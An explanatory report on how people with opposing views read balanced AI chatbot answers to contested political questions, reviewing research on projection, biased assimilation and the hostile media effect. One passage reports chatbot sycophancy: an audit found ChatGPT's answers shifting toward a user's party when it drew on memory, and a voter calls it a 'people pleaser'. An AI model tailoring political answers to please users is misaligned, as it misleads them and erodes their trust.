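# Whether people on opposing sides read a balanced AI answer as agreeing with them

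## What a balanced answer is and the ways it can be read

People regularly ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about abortion, gun control, immigration and other contested questions, on which large groups disagree because of values, disputed evidence or both. A chatbot will often respond with a balanced answer, which presents more than one side and does not plainly endorse any. Some people with strong views may read such an answer as supporting their own position, and others may read it as biased against them. Researchers studied both kinds of misreading in political messages and news reports well before chatbots existed. Few studies have tested balanced chatbot answers directly, and much of the newer research measures something related, such as whether readers like the answer.

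### One answer, three readings

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected Americans' ratings of chatbot answers on 20 contested issues, including whether a city should move part of its police budget to social services. To get balanced answers, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write one short paragraph from each side's perspective and a closing sentence that acknowledged trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The answer below has the same structure, but it is an invented illustration and does not come from their study.

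> Supporters argue that police officers spend much of their time on mental illness, homelessness and addiction, and that trained social workers could handle many of those calls better. They also expect spending on prevention to reduce crime later. Opponents argue that a smaller police budget could slow the response to violent crime, and that the neighbourhoods with the most crime would suffer first. They would prefer to add social services without taking money from the police. The choice involves trade-offs, and reasonable people weigh them differently.

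Suppose a supporter and an opponent of the policy both read this answer. The supporter might say it agrees with her, because the first paragraph makes her case well and she takes the second for a formality. The opponent might say it agrees with him, because the warning about violent crime comes later and seems decisive to him. Both would be projecting, which means reading their own view into a message that does not state it.

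They might equally say "it favours the other side". The supporter could object that the opponents got the last word. The opponent could object that the supporters went first, and that the answer gave a (to him) reckless proposal a respectful hearing at all. Taking a balanced message to favour the other side is a hostile reading. Or both might say "it takes no side", which is correct, since the text contains two cases and no verdict. The order of the paragraphs can contribute to either error, so swapping them would not remove the problem.

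### Four kinds of answer that sound balanced

A reader would be right to say that this answer takes no side, but some answers that sound much like it do take one.

A careful reader should conclude that the illustration reports both sides' arguments and leaves open which side is right.

A chatbot can instead decline to take a side. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a West Virginia voter named Adam Johnson went through his ballot with ChatGPT, which replied that it should not tell him how to vote but could compare candidates against criteria he chose. Read correctly, a refusal means only that the chatbot has withheld a view, and it implies nothing about the merits of the question or whether the chatbot agrees with the reader. A bare refusal is not strictly a balanced answer, because it presents no sides, though a reader may well remember it as even-handed.

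The hedged verdict is harder to interpret. Hedging weakens a statement by adding qualifications, opposing arguments or expressions of uncertainty. A hedged verdict on the police question might read, "The case for a small shift looks somewhat stronger, but the evidence comes from a few cities and a large cut could be risky." This answer leans weakly towards a small shift, so anyone who reports that it took no side or that it fully supported the policy has misread it. Each side can also read it selectively, by attending only to the half of the sentence that favours its view.

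Finally, an answer can separate the factual part of a question from the value part. Suppose studies show that crisis teams reduce arrests. An answer could report that finding and add that whether the city should fund the teams by cutting the police depends on the city's priorities. This answer takes a position on the fact and none on the policy. A supporter who takes the factual claim as an endorsement of the whole proposal has understood the claim but read too much into it. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose policy questions driven by values, such as whether to favour carbon taxes, over factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing, but the questions people ask chatbots can easily contain both.

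This split also helps to identify verdict avoidance, which means listing points on each side without giving an assessment, even when one is warranted. If good studies had settled whether crisis teams reduce arrests, an answer that said only "some say yes, others say no" would avoid a verdict it ought to give. A reader who reported that this answer "took no side" would have read it accurately, even though the answer itself is at fault.

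### Four things a study can measure

Researchers can ask people several questions to learn how they interpret a balanced answer, but the results of one question can't replace those of another.

| Measurement | What it captures | A survey question that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived stance | The position a reader says the answer took on the question | "Did this answer support moving police funds to social services, oppose it, or take no position?" |
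| Perceived slant | The party or side a reader thinks the answer favours | "Did this answer favour Democrats, Republicans or neither?" |
| Approval | A reader's rating of the answer as good, fair or acceptable, whichever side they think it takes | "How strongly do you agree that this was a good answer?" |
| Attitude change | A shift in the reader's own position | "How strongly do you support or oppose moving police funds to social services?", before and after reading |

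An answer that reaches no conclusion but gives one side more room or better arguments has a slant but no stance. A reader can say, without contradiction, that such an answer took no position and that it favoured the Democrats.

Slant is also different from approval. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal could have no slant and still win little approval, because it gives people nothing they can use.

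A reader can approve of a balanced answer without thinking that it agrees with them. The opponent of the police proposal may like the illustration because it states his argument in terms he would use himself, while knowing that it does not endorse him. In the ratings that Stray and colleagues gathered, approval of the balanced answers differed between the two sides by less than 5% on average. One would expect such a small difference whether both sides understood the answers and liked them or each side thought the answers had backed it. The ratings cannot be used to tell which happened, because the statements that readers rated covered approval, bias, fairness, how well the answer summarised the issue, whether it included the reader's view, and trust in and future use of the model, but not which position the answer took.

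Stray and colleagues found that responses to all their statements correlated strongly, and they interpret this as a single underlying attitude of approval. Someone who likes an answer also tends to call it fair and unbiased. A study of perceived stance therefore has to ask about stance explicitly, because adding more questions about fairness would not measure it.

Attitude change is even less closely tied to how a person reads the answer. Someone can read a balanced answer correctly and still shift their view because it included a good argument they hadn't met before. A person who misreads it completely can keep the same position and become more confident in it.

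### Two rival predictions and a third possibility

If projection dominates, supporters and opponents of the police proposal will each tend to say that the answer agrees with them. If hostile reading dominates, each side will tend to say that the answer favours the other. Older experiments with messages from human sources lend some support to each prediction.

A reader may count a balanced answer as support for their own view or dismiss it as biased. Both errors plausibly stem from motivated reasoning, which means weighing information in a way that protects a conclusion one wants to keep. Because either error can protect that conclusion, we cannot predict which one will occur from motivated reasoning alone. Something else must also matter, perhaps how vague the text is or what the reader already believes about its source.

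The third possibility is that most people read the answer correctly. This is plausible because many balanced answers end with an explicit statement that reasonable people disagree, and people with strong views can still understand that statement. But if equal numbers of supporters read the answer as agreeing with them and as opposing them, their average perceived stance will be in the middle, as it would be if they had all understood the answer. Researchers therefore need to compare individual responses with a position assigned to the text in advance.

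Unlike a printed article, a chatbot can adapt its answer to the reader. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and where it occurs, a user who says "it agrees with me" may be right. Johnson, the voter in the NPR report, called ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser". The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit at Princeton University in which 160 people put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts. When the chatbot could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The shift is small, and two AI models scored the slant, so the result does not show that any reader noticed. Still, an experiment on projection should give both sides the same text, because otherwise a difference in what people report may reflect a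 difference in what they received.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

In American surveys from 2026, the share of adults who use chatbots for political or election information ranges from 8% to about 44%. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that 8% of 5,273 US adults were using chatbots for election information in mid-October, about three weeks before the midterms. The high figure comes from Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 adults. About 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves about 44% who do so at least sometimes.

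Part of the gap exists because politics is a much wider subject than one election. The wording probably explains much of the rest. Verasight asked people why they use chatbots to learn about politics and offered "never" as one of the options, so the question was worded as if respondents already did what it was measuring. That is one reason to treat 44% as a ceiling. Another is that Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that only 49% of adults use chatbots at all. If both figures were right, roughly nine in ten chatbot users would be consulting them about politics. By October, only 15% of users were consulting them about the election, according to the local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026).

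The measured share of people who get news from AI depends on which answers the pollster counts. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% did so at least sometimes in August, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 20% said "rarely", and including them would raise the share to 35%. Gallup's May poll, reported in Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026), found that 7% relied on AI for news a great deal or a fair amount, and 57% not at all. A May survey of registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, measured plans rather than behaviour and found that 15% expected to seek political information from chatbots.

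All of these questions may miss people who never open a chatbot but read AI-written summaries in search results. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of adults see such summaries at least sometimes.

Most political queries do not call for a balanced answer. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes political scientist Jonathan Nagler's analysis of logged conversations with Grok and ChatGPT. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and requests for facts, such as the date of an election, far outnumbered requests for a judgment. Pew's October survey offers a rough check: 40% of those who used chatbots for election information, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate. That is still several million people, and it leaves out everyone who asks about abortion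 or policing with no election in mind. These surveys and logs measure only use, not perceived stance, perceived slant, approval or attitude change.

### What goes wrong if both sides feel backed

If projection turned out to be common, the supporter and the opponent of the police proposal would each finish the conversation more confident, because a machine that many people regard as well informed seemed to agree with them. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR of a similar worry, that a chatbot may select material that reinforces the way a user already leans, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". Projection could have this effect even if the chatbot gave both people the same text. The two might then quote it against each other. In the Verasight poll, about 8% of adults said they use chatbots to gather information to win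 an argument.

Developers would have trouble noticing if people on opposing sides each read a balanced answer as agreeing with them. Both would probably rate the answer highly, and a company that tracks approval would count it as a success.

Hostile reading would at least be visible in complaints, but it is also harmful. Stray and colleagues argue that one information source everyone trusts is better than several conflicting ones, each trusted by one camp. If supporters and opponents both conclude that a balanced chatbot is biased toward the other side, they have a reason to switch to one that openly favors their own.

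## Older experiments in which people found support in mixed or vague messages

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists and political scientists studied how people find support for their own opinions in mixed or vague messages. They used conflicting evidence about the death penalty, vague promises from election candidates, and a comedian who never broke character. Some researchers asked people what position the speaker held, which is close to measuring perceived stance. Researchers didn't ask this in the most famous experiment, the one on the death penalty, although its materials most resemble a balanced answer.

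### The same two studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) proposed in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* that people with strong opinions accept confirming evidence at face value but examine contrary evidence critically. They called this biased assimilation. To test it, they surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half of them supporters and half opponents. All 48 read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not.

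Guess and Coppock (2020), in the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, set out the procedure, which they later repeated:

1. A student read a card with the result of one study. She reported how much it had changed her view of the death penalty and her belief in deterrence, on scales from −8 to 8.
2. She read how the study worked, what its critics said and how its researchers replied.
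3. She rated how well the researchers had conducted the study and how convincing it was, and wrote a short explanation.
4. She reported her change of view again, then repeated all the steps with the other study.

Lord and colleagues showed some students the favourable result first and others the same result second. They also varied which result came from a comparison over time and which from a comparison between states, so a weakness in one method can't explain what they found.

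| Average answer, on scales from −8 to 8 | Supporters (24) | Opponents (24) |
|---|---|---|
| How well conducted: study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well conducted: study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study that found deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study that found none | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Self-reported change in support for the death penalty after both studies | +1.5 | −1.7 |

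Each group thought better of the study that agreed with it. But opponents rated even their own side's study about zero for persuasiveness, so they "found support" mainly by judging the other study to be worse.

The step-by-step reports suggest how this happened. When students had seen only the result cards, both groups moved with the evidence. Supporters reported shifting 1.3 points towards the death penalty after the favourable result and 0.7 points away from it after the unfavourable one. Opponents reported shifts in the same directions, of 0.4 and 0.9 points. The groups diverged only after reading the details and criticisms. Supporters then said that even the unfavourable study had moved them 0.7 points towards the death penalty, and opponents said that the favourable one had moved them 0.9 points away. Any study has weaknesses, and a reader who dislikes the result has a reason to look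 for them. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, observed this more directly in two experiments. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, put more effort into refuting them and judged them weaker.

The uneven ratings are a form of approval, because they concern the quality of the evidence. The reported shifts are attitude change, and researchers call this result polarization because the groups said they had moved further apart. Neither result measures perceived stance, since a student could have produced both while correctly saying that she had read one study on each side. The experiment does suggest a plausible route to projection, because a reader who finds one half of a balanced answer much stronger may later remember the whole answer as favoring the side that half supports.

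Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, studied reactions to political arguments, which are closer than research findings to what a chatbot writes. Their participants read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. They rated the arguments they already agreed with as stronger and thought of counterarguments to the others. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they preferred their own side's. Participants' attitudes were more extreme after the task than before, especially among people who knew a lot about politics or held strong views to begin with. These are again measures of approval and attitude change.

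### Later experiments did not find that readers moved apart

The uneven ratings have replicated well. In 2014 Guess and Coppock gave the original mix of evidence to 50 supporters and 68 opponents of the death penalty online. Supporters rated the favourable study 4.1 points more convincing than the unfavourable one, and opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing. Supporters again reported moving towards the death penalty, by 2.6 points, and opponents reported moving away from it, by 3.1 points. Both shifts were larger than in 1979.

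Guess and Coppock nevertheless reject the conclusion that mixed evidence drives people apart, for two reasons.

Lord and colleagues asked students to estimate how much their own views had changed. People may not be good at this, and a supporter who has just written a paragraph against the unfavourable study may well report feeling more convinced. Other researchers repeated the experiment but measured attitudes before and after. According to Guess and Coppock, none of these replications found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that some people do move from a moderate position to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence, but that this is infrequent. They distinguished this from a shift in which someone with no view at first arrives at a moderate one. The two accounts are compatible, since a few people can become more extreme without moving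 the average.

The other reason is that the original experiment had no control group. Everyone read the same mixture, so nobody can know what the students would have reported after reading something else, or after just thinking about the death penalty for as long. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned people to read pairs of reports that both supported deterrence, both counted against it, or were mixed or neutral. If people react against evidence that conflicts with their views, opponents of the death penalty who read more evidence for deterrence should become more opposed.

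The corrected figures in the article's *Errata* cover 686 people. Replacing two unfavourable reports with two favourable ones would raise support for the death penalty by an estimated 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 points among opponents, on a seven-point scale. The estimate for opponents is small, and neither of the two effects behind it was statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that the evidence persuaded them. But there is no sign that they moved in the opposite direction, as polarization would require.

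An experiment on the minimum wage, with 1,169 participants, gave clearer results. Videos in favour of a higher minimum wage moved its opponents about 0.8 points towards it on a seven-point scale, and videos against it moved its supporters about 0.5 points away. Guess and Coppock also ran a third experiment, on gun control, and found no evidence of backlash in any of the three. Splitting the samples by party, ideology or strength of opinion did not change this overall result.

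So a person can call a study poor and still be influenced by it a little. This makes a balanced chatbot answer less likely to push the supporter and the opponent of the police proposal further apart, even if each thinks the other side's paragraph is weak. It doesn't show whether they would misread the answer, because Guess and Coppock measured attitude change and, in their replication, ratings of evidence.

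### Uneven ratings without any motive

The uneven ratings may not come from motivated reasoning. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that the standard experiments often can't establish it as the cause. In a common design, researchers describe the same method to everyone but vary whether it led to a welcome or an unwelcome result. If people rate the method lower after an unwelcome result, the researchers infer a motive. But an unwelcome result is usually also surprising, given what the person already believed, and a surprising result is a reason to suspect a mistake. The lower rating may therefore reflect what the notes to a podcast interview with Tappin, *How does your identity influence what you believe?*, call "plain old boring prior beliefs" rather than a motive.

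Suppose a supporter of the death penalty thinks there is an 80% chance that it deters murder, and an opponent thinks there is a 20% chance. Neither cares which answer is true. Both assume that half of all studies on the subject are sound and half are flawed, and that sound studies get the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 50% of the time.

The supporter reads a study that found no deterrence. She gives that finding a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 if the study is sound and 0.5 if it is flawed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts the chance that the study is sound at 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5), or 34%. For a study that found deterrence, the same calculation gives 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or 60%. She therefore considers the study that agrees with her almost twice as likely to be sound, although she rated both equally before she saw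 their results.

Her belief about deterrence changes as well. A study has a 0.7 probability of finding deterrence if the death penalty deters murder and a 0.3 probability if it doesn't. A finding of deterrence therefore multiplies her odds that the penalty deters murder by 7/3, and the contrary finding multiplies them by 3/7. The opponent's odds start lower but change by the same factors.

| | Supporter | Opponent |
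|---|---|---|
| Chance that the study finding deterrence is sound, judged alone | 60% | 34% |
| Chance that the study finding none is sound, judged alone | 34% | 60% |
| Belief in deterrence before reading | 80% | 20% |
| After only the study that found deterrence | 90% | 37% |
| After only the study that found none | 63% | 10% |
| After both | 80% | 20% |

Both readers rate the evidence unevenly and move toward whichever study they read, but their views don't change after reading the mixed pair. Guess and Coppock observed roughly the same pattern in people, apart from the self-reported shifts.

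Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that people can polarize after seeing mixed evidence even if they evaluate it without bias. This can happen when readers start with different information about whose research is reliable. If a supporter has good grounds to think that the favourable study has an 80% chance of being sound and the unfavourable one only 20%, reading both raises her belief from 80% to 93%. An opponent with the reverse information drops from 20% to 7%, and neither reader has made an error of reasoning.

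None of this proves that motives play no role. Edwards and Smith's participants worked harder to refute arguments that went against their beliefs, and either a wish to be right or simple surprise could explain this. To separate the two explanations, a study would need people who hold the same prior belief but differ in what they want to be true, and such people are hard to find.

On the Bayesian objection, a reader's prior beliefs can justify her finding one paragraph of a balanced chatbot answer more believable than the other. They can't justify her reporting that the answer endorsed her position when it contained no endorsement, because that is a mistake about the text. Her prior beliefs do matter when she is judging what the author privately thinks. If she believes that her side is right and that the author is well informed, she has some reason to guess that the author agrees with her.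 Questions about a message and questions about its source can therefore produce different amounts of apparent projection, and the remaining experiments asked mostly about sources.

### Vague candidates

Election candidates often avoid precise promises. Suppose a seven-point scale runs from large tax cuts to large tax rises, and a voter stands at 2. A candidate commits only to somewhere between 2 and 6. With nothing else to go on, the voter should expect him to end up around 4, two points from her. If she expects 3, she is projecting, because she perceives his stance as closer to hers than his words justify. *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Tomz and Van Houweling, 2009) expresses this as |v − μ̂| < |v − μ|, where v is the voter's position, μ is the position the evidence leads one to expect, and μ̂ is the position the voter actually expects.

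Political scientists long looked for projection in election surveys that ask people to place both themselves and the candidates on a scale of political positions. If voters project, they should place candidates they like close to themselves and candidates they dislike further away. But the same pattern appears if voters already know where the candidates stand and then like the ones who agree with them, or if a popular candidate persuades supporters to adopt his position. Tomz and Van Houweling describe the literature on projection as extensive but inconclusive.

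They add further obstacles. Candidates choose when to be vague, presumably in front of audiences who won't mind. Voters pay more attention to candidates they already like, and so learn more about them. And when a voter is unsure where a candidate stands, a placement on a scale can't show whether the candidate was vague or the voter wasn't listening.

Tomz and Van Houweling dealt with these problems by writing the candidates' statements themselves. In their survey experiments, a nationally representative sample of American adults chose between candidates who stated their positions more or less precisely. On average, vagueness did not put voters off and may have attracted them. When the candidates had party labels, people were optimistic about how close vague candidates from their own party were to their views, but not pessimistic about how far away vague candidates from the other party were.

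The theory that people see candidates they like as closer to their own views, and candidates they dislike as further away, predicts both effects, but only the first appeared. Vagueness helped a candidate with voters already inclined to like him and did him no corresponding harm with voters inclined to dislike him.

But not everyone who preferred a vague candidate had misjudged him. Some voters may enjoy a gamble, since a candidate who could end up anywhere from 2 to 6 might turn out to be ideal. Tomz and Van Houweling tested this by reasoning that if the precise candidate stands exactly where the voter does, the gamble can't improve on him, so even a voter who likes risk should choose him. Some participants behaved in ways that risk-taking could not explain. Other voters might take vagueness as a sign of flexibility, particularly if they are unsure of their own view. People who felt uncertain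 about their policy preferences did tend to embrace vague candidates when no party labels were present. Voters can like a candidate for his open mind without holding a false belief about where he stands.

Older evidence suggests that a message can invite this kind of optimism even without a party label. Tomz and Van Houweling cite research on the false consensus effect, in which people who don't know others' views overestimate how far those others agree with them. According to that research, people do this however they feel about the group. A chatbot that declines to give an opinion is similar in this one respect, because users don't know its views.

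But a vague candidate differs from a balanced answer because everyone assumes that the candidate has a position or will have to adopt one, so voters are right to guess at it. The answer about police budgets in the first section is quite specific about both sides' arguments, and readers have no hidden position to work out unless they assume that the chatbot has one.

### Stephen Colbert's real opinions

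On *The Colbert Report*, an American comedy programme, Stephen Colbert played a conservative commentator and almost never broke character. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) reasoned that viewers therefore had few clues about what he believed and would use their own politics to work it out. They showed 332 students at a large Midwestern university a three-minute clip in which Colbert interviewed Amy Goodman, a left-wing radio host. He introduced her as a "super liberal lefty" and told her that conservatives were right and liberals wrong. The students then said how far they agreed with statements about Colbert's sincerity, his politics and his feelings towards liberals.

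Liberal and conservative students found Colbert equally funny. But the more conservative students were, the more they tended to think that he only pretended to joke and meant what he said about liberals. Conservative students were also more likely to think that he disliked liberal groups and was socially conservative. A similar tendency to call him a Republican narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

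In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Truth or Satire*, LaMarre said that conservatives understood that Colbert was parodying a conservative, but believed that his true target was liberal thinking. She said the press had misread the finding as showing that conservatives didn't get the joke. So both sides recognized the satire but differed over whose side Colbert was on. This disagreement about perceived stance makes the study the closest of the older ones to the question of how people read chatbots.

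The Colbert study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Its statistical model predicts that a "very liberal" student and a "very conservative" one, six steps apart on the ideology scale, would differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point question about whether Colbert is socially conservative. Political ideology added only 2.4 percentage points to the share of variation in the answers that the model explained. For the questions about his sincerity, it added 6.3 points, which still leaves most of the differences between students unexplained. More than two thirds of the students called themselves independents, and a sample with more committed partisans might have shown larger differences.

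The study also has no comparison group. LaMarre and colleagues showed everyone the same clip, so we can't tell whether the gap between liberals and conservatives would have closed if Colbert had made his opinions plain. Most of the students had watched the programme before and may already have had an opinion of him.

Most importantly, the clip was not balanced. Colbert's literal words favoured conservatives and his irony favoured liberals. LaMarre and colleagues describe the character as a parody of conservative pundits, which is much how liberals who thought he was joking read him. It is therefore possible that only the conservatives who took him at face value misread him. A stronger test would use a message that supports neither reading, so that any agreement people found in it would have to come from them.

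LaMarre and colleagues also asked whether these perceptions affect opinions. Conservative students were more favourable to the military's practice of embedding journalists with troops in Iraq, and they were more likely to think that Colbert favoured it too. Once the analysis took account of what students thought Colbert believed, their ideology no longer predicted their own opinion. LaMarre and colleagues take this to mean that the perceived views of an ambiguous source can strengthen people's own. But they asked about students' opinions and Colbert's in the same survey, so a student who already supported the practice could have attributed her own opinion to a comedian she liked. The researchers concede that this analysis was cursory. The election surveys have a similar problem, since nobody can tell from them whether agreement came before or after liking.

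LaMarre and colleagues describe an earlier study, from 1974, of the television comedy *All in the Family*, whose main character, Archie Bunker, was a parody of a bigot. The producer, Norman Lear, expected viewers to see through Bunker's logic. By their account, viewers who shared Bunker's politics liked him and thought he expressed legitimate views, while viewers who disagreed with him saw the negative character Lear intended. The study is mostly about approval of a character, and viewers could approve of Bunker without misjudging what the programme's makers thought.

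### When projection appeared, and whether a chatbot's answer fits

People in these studies were most likely to find their own view in a message when its author gave no clear verdict, when the wording was vague, and when they already liked the source. No single experiment varied all three conditions, and they aren't equally important. The evidence about vagueness and liking comes mainly from Tomz and Van Houweling's research on candidates. Students rated the death penalty studies unevenly even though the studies were specific and came from researchers they had never heard of.

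A balanced answer meets the condition about the verdict by definition. However, many chatbot answers also say that reasonable people disagree, or that the chatbot won't take a side. Colbert said nothing like this to his viewers, and neither did a candidate who promised something between 2 and 6. It is quite possible that one such sentence removes most of the projection we would expect from the older studies, but none of them tested this.

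Some balanced AI answers are vaguer than others. An answer that presents each side's arguments in a separate paragraph leaves little doubt about what each side thinks. A hedged verdict is closer to a candidate's vague promise, because the reader has to judge how strong its position is. This evidence suggests that readers would project their own views onto hedged verdicts more than onto answers that only report both sides.

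The source is the hardest condition to assess, because a chatbot has no party label and people differ in how much they trust it. A regular user who finds it helpful may assume that it agrees with her, as voters did with vague candidates from their own party. Tomz and Van Houweling's results suggest that someone who suspects it of political bias would simply not make that assumption. But research on the hostile media effect, in which partisans see even-handed news reports as slanted against them, suggests that he may conclude that the answer favours the other side.

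## Older experiments in which people saw balanced reports as hostile

Biased assimilation should lead each side of a dispute to find support in an even-handed news report. In the hostile media effect, both sides complain instead that the report favours their opponents. Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, two of the psychologists who ran the death penalty experiment, also produced the best-known evidence for this effect. Experiments on it mostly ask people how far a report leans and in which direction, so they measure perceived slant.

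### Television news about the Beirut massacre

*The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) reports mixed results from a first search for the effect in the 1980 US presidential election. Three days before the vote, the researchers telephoned 160 registered voters. Two thirds thought the media had been fair, but 89% of those who saw favouritism thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular newspaper and magazine articles, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. The contest was over by then, and few of these people felt strongly about either man.

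Vallone and colleagues then chose an issue that people cared about more. In September 1982, Lebanese militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Chatila refugee camps in Beirut, shortly after the Israeli army had moved into the west of the city. The researchers showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it. Most watched in small groups that included students from both sides and neutral students.

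| Average answer | Pro-Israeli (68) | Neutral or mixed (49) | Pro-Arab (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
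| Share of neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each camp thought that both the programmes and the editors personally favoured the other side. The question about the editors is the closest to perceived stance, although it is about the source rather than the text. The last row is hard to explain as wishful thinking. Partisans would presumably like to believe that the news would win neutral viewers over to their side, but both camps expected it to do the opposite.

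Within each camp, the students who said they knew most about the conflict saw the most bias against their side, so ignorance doesn't explain the result either. A well-informed viewer can think of more facts that the programme left out.

The experiment's one serious weakness is that nobody established whether the coverage was balanced, so the ratings show only that the two camps can't both have been right. The neutral students' averages were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students on every question, and the two groups nearly agreed on the content of the programmes. Vallone and colleagues advise against concluding that the 27 pro-Arab students did most of the misreading, because Americans who call themselves neutral may lean towards Israel without realising it, and because the better-informed neutral students gave ratings about midway between the two camps.

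### Three explanations

A chapter on the effect in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* describes three mechanisms that could cause it. The police budget answer from the first section can illustrate all three.

In selective recall, people remember the passages hostile to their side better than the ones that support it. A supporter of moving money to social services would remember the warning about slower responses to violent crime and forget some of the case for trained social workers.

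With selective categorization, both readers remember the same sentences but sort them differently. Most people would call "the choice involves trade-offs" neutral, but the supporter might count it as a point against the proposal, and the opponent might think it plays down his objection.

If the readers have different standards, they agree about what the text contains but disagree about what it should have contained. Suppose the supporter believes that 80% of the good arguments are on her side, and the opponent believes the same of his. A text that divides its space equally gives each side 30 percentage points less than its reader considers fair. Ross told the Washington Post that if one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it is white, both will accuse someone who says it is grey of bias. Vallone and colleagues also use this explanation to reconcile their result with the death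 penalty experiment. Someone who has spent years accepting evidence for their side and dismissing the rest will end up with a lopsided idea of what a fair selection looks like.

The Beirut experiment gave some support to this last explanation. The camps described the content differently, but they still disagreed about whether the programmes were fair after Vallone and colleagues statistically adjusted for that difference. According to the *Handbook*, selective categorization was the most plausible mechanism in later experiments that used a more stringent test.

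It matters which explanation is right, because a reader with different standards understands the answer's stance and objects only to its slant. Where good evidence has settled a question, she might be right to object. A reader who sorts neutral sentences as hostile has misread the text, and could easily get the stance wrong too. The later experiments therefore make hostile readings more worrying for balanced answers, but slant ratings don't show how many of the people who complain have also misjudged the stance.

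### How large the effect is

The Beirut students showed an absolute effect, in which each side sees bias against itself. In a relative effect, both sides think a text leans the same way but disagree about how far. On the nine-point scale above, average ratings of 3 and 7 would be an absolute effect, and 6 and 8 a relative one. Researchers can use the relative version to study reports that really are slanted. It also fits some opinions about chatbots. Harrison (2025) describes research in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in chatbots' answers, so Democrats were not reporting bias against their own side.

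Krismer's master's thesis, *The Hostile Media Effect* (University of Vienna, 2020), combined 46 results from 23 studies. It included only experiments in which people on both sides rated a specific text or programme on a scale from biased towards one side to biased towards the other. The average gap between the sides was 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). If ratings follow a bell curve, this means the average opponent of a policy would rate a report as more favourable to the policy than about three quarters of supporters would. Four tests found no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

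Krismer classed a result as absolute if the two camps' averages fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. The gap between the camps averaged 0.83 in absolute results and 0.35 in those he classed as relative, though the difference was not statistically significant. The difference also follows partly from his definition, because a wide gap is more likely to straddle the midpoint than a narrow one.

The Beirut experiment is a poor guide to the typical effect. Its gap of 2.24 is the largest of the 46, and effects have tended to be smaller in later studies. A gap between average ratings also doesn't show how many people read a text as hostile, since a minority with extreme ratings could produce much of it.

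### The same text as a news article and as a student's essay

If people sometimes see mixed evidence as friendly and sometimes as hostile, something other than the mixture must explain the difference. Gunther and Schmitt (2004), in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, tested whether the kind of publication did. They recruited readers from groups with a stake in genetically modified food, including biotechnology researchers who favoured it and members of a food cooperative that opposed it. Everyone read the same information on the subject, but some believed that it came from a national newspaper, and others that a college student had written it as an essay.

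The newspaper version produced the usual result: neutral readers thought it fair, the researchers thought it biased against modified food, and the cooperative's members thought it biased in favour. When partisans believed they were reading an essay, they no longer saw it as hostile. Gunther explained in *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?*, from the UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences, that on some measures they even thought the essay favoured their own view. Krismer calculates a gap of 0.81 for the newspaper and 0.12 for the essay. The second figure is too close to zero to count as an effect in either direction, so by his measure partisans saw the essay as neither hostile nor favourable to their own view.

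Gunther and Schmitt's explanation is that people read a national newspaper article differently from a student's essay because the article reaches more people. Someone reading the essay thinks only about her own opinion, and she protects it by giving more weight to the parts that support it. With the article, she also thinks about everyone else who will see it. People tend to believe that the media influence others more than themselves, which researchers call the third-person effect. She therefore worries that other readers will be easily misled, and passages that would not have bothered her in an essay seem dangerous. Gunther and two colleagues later described the hostile and the friendly reading as "two ends of the same continuum". The audience explanation also fits the Beirut students' expectation that neutral viewers would turn against their side.

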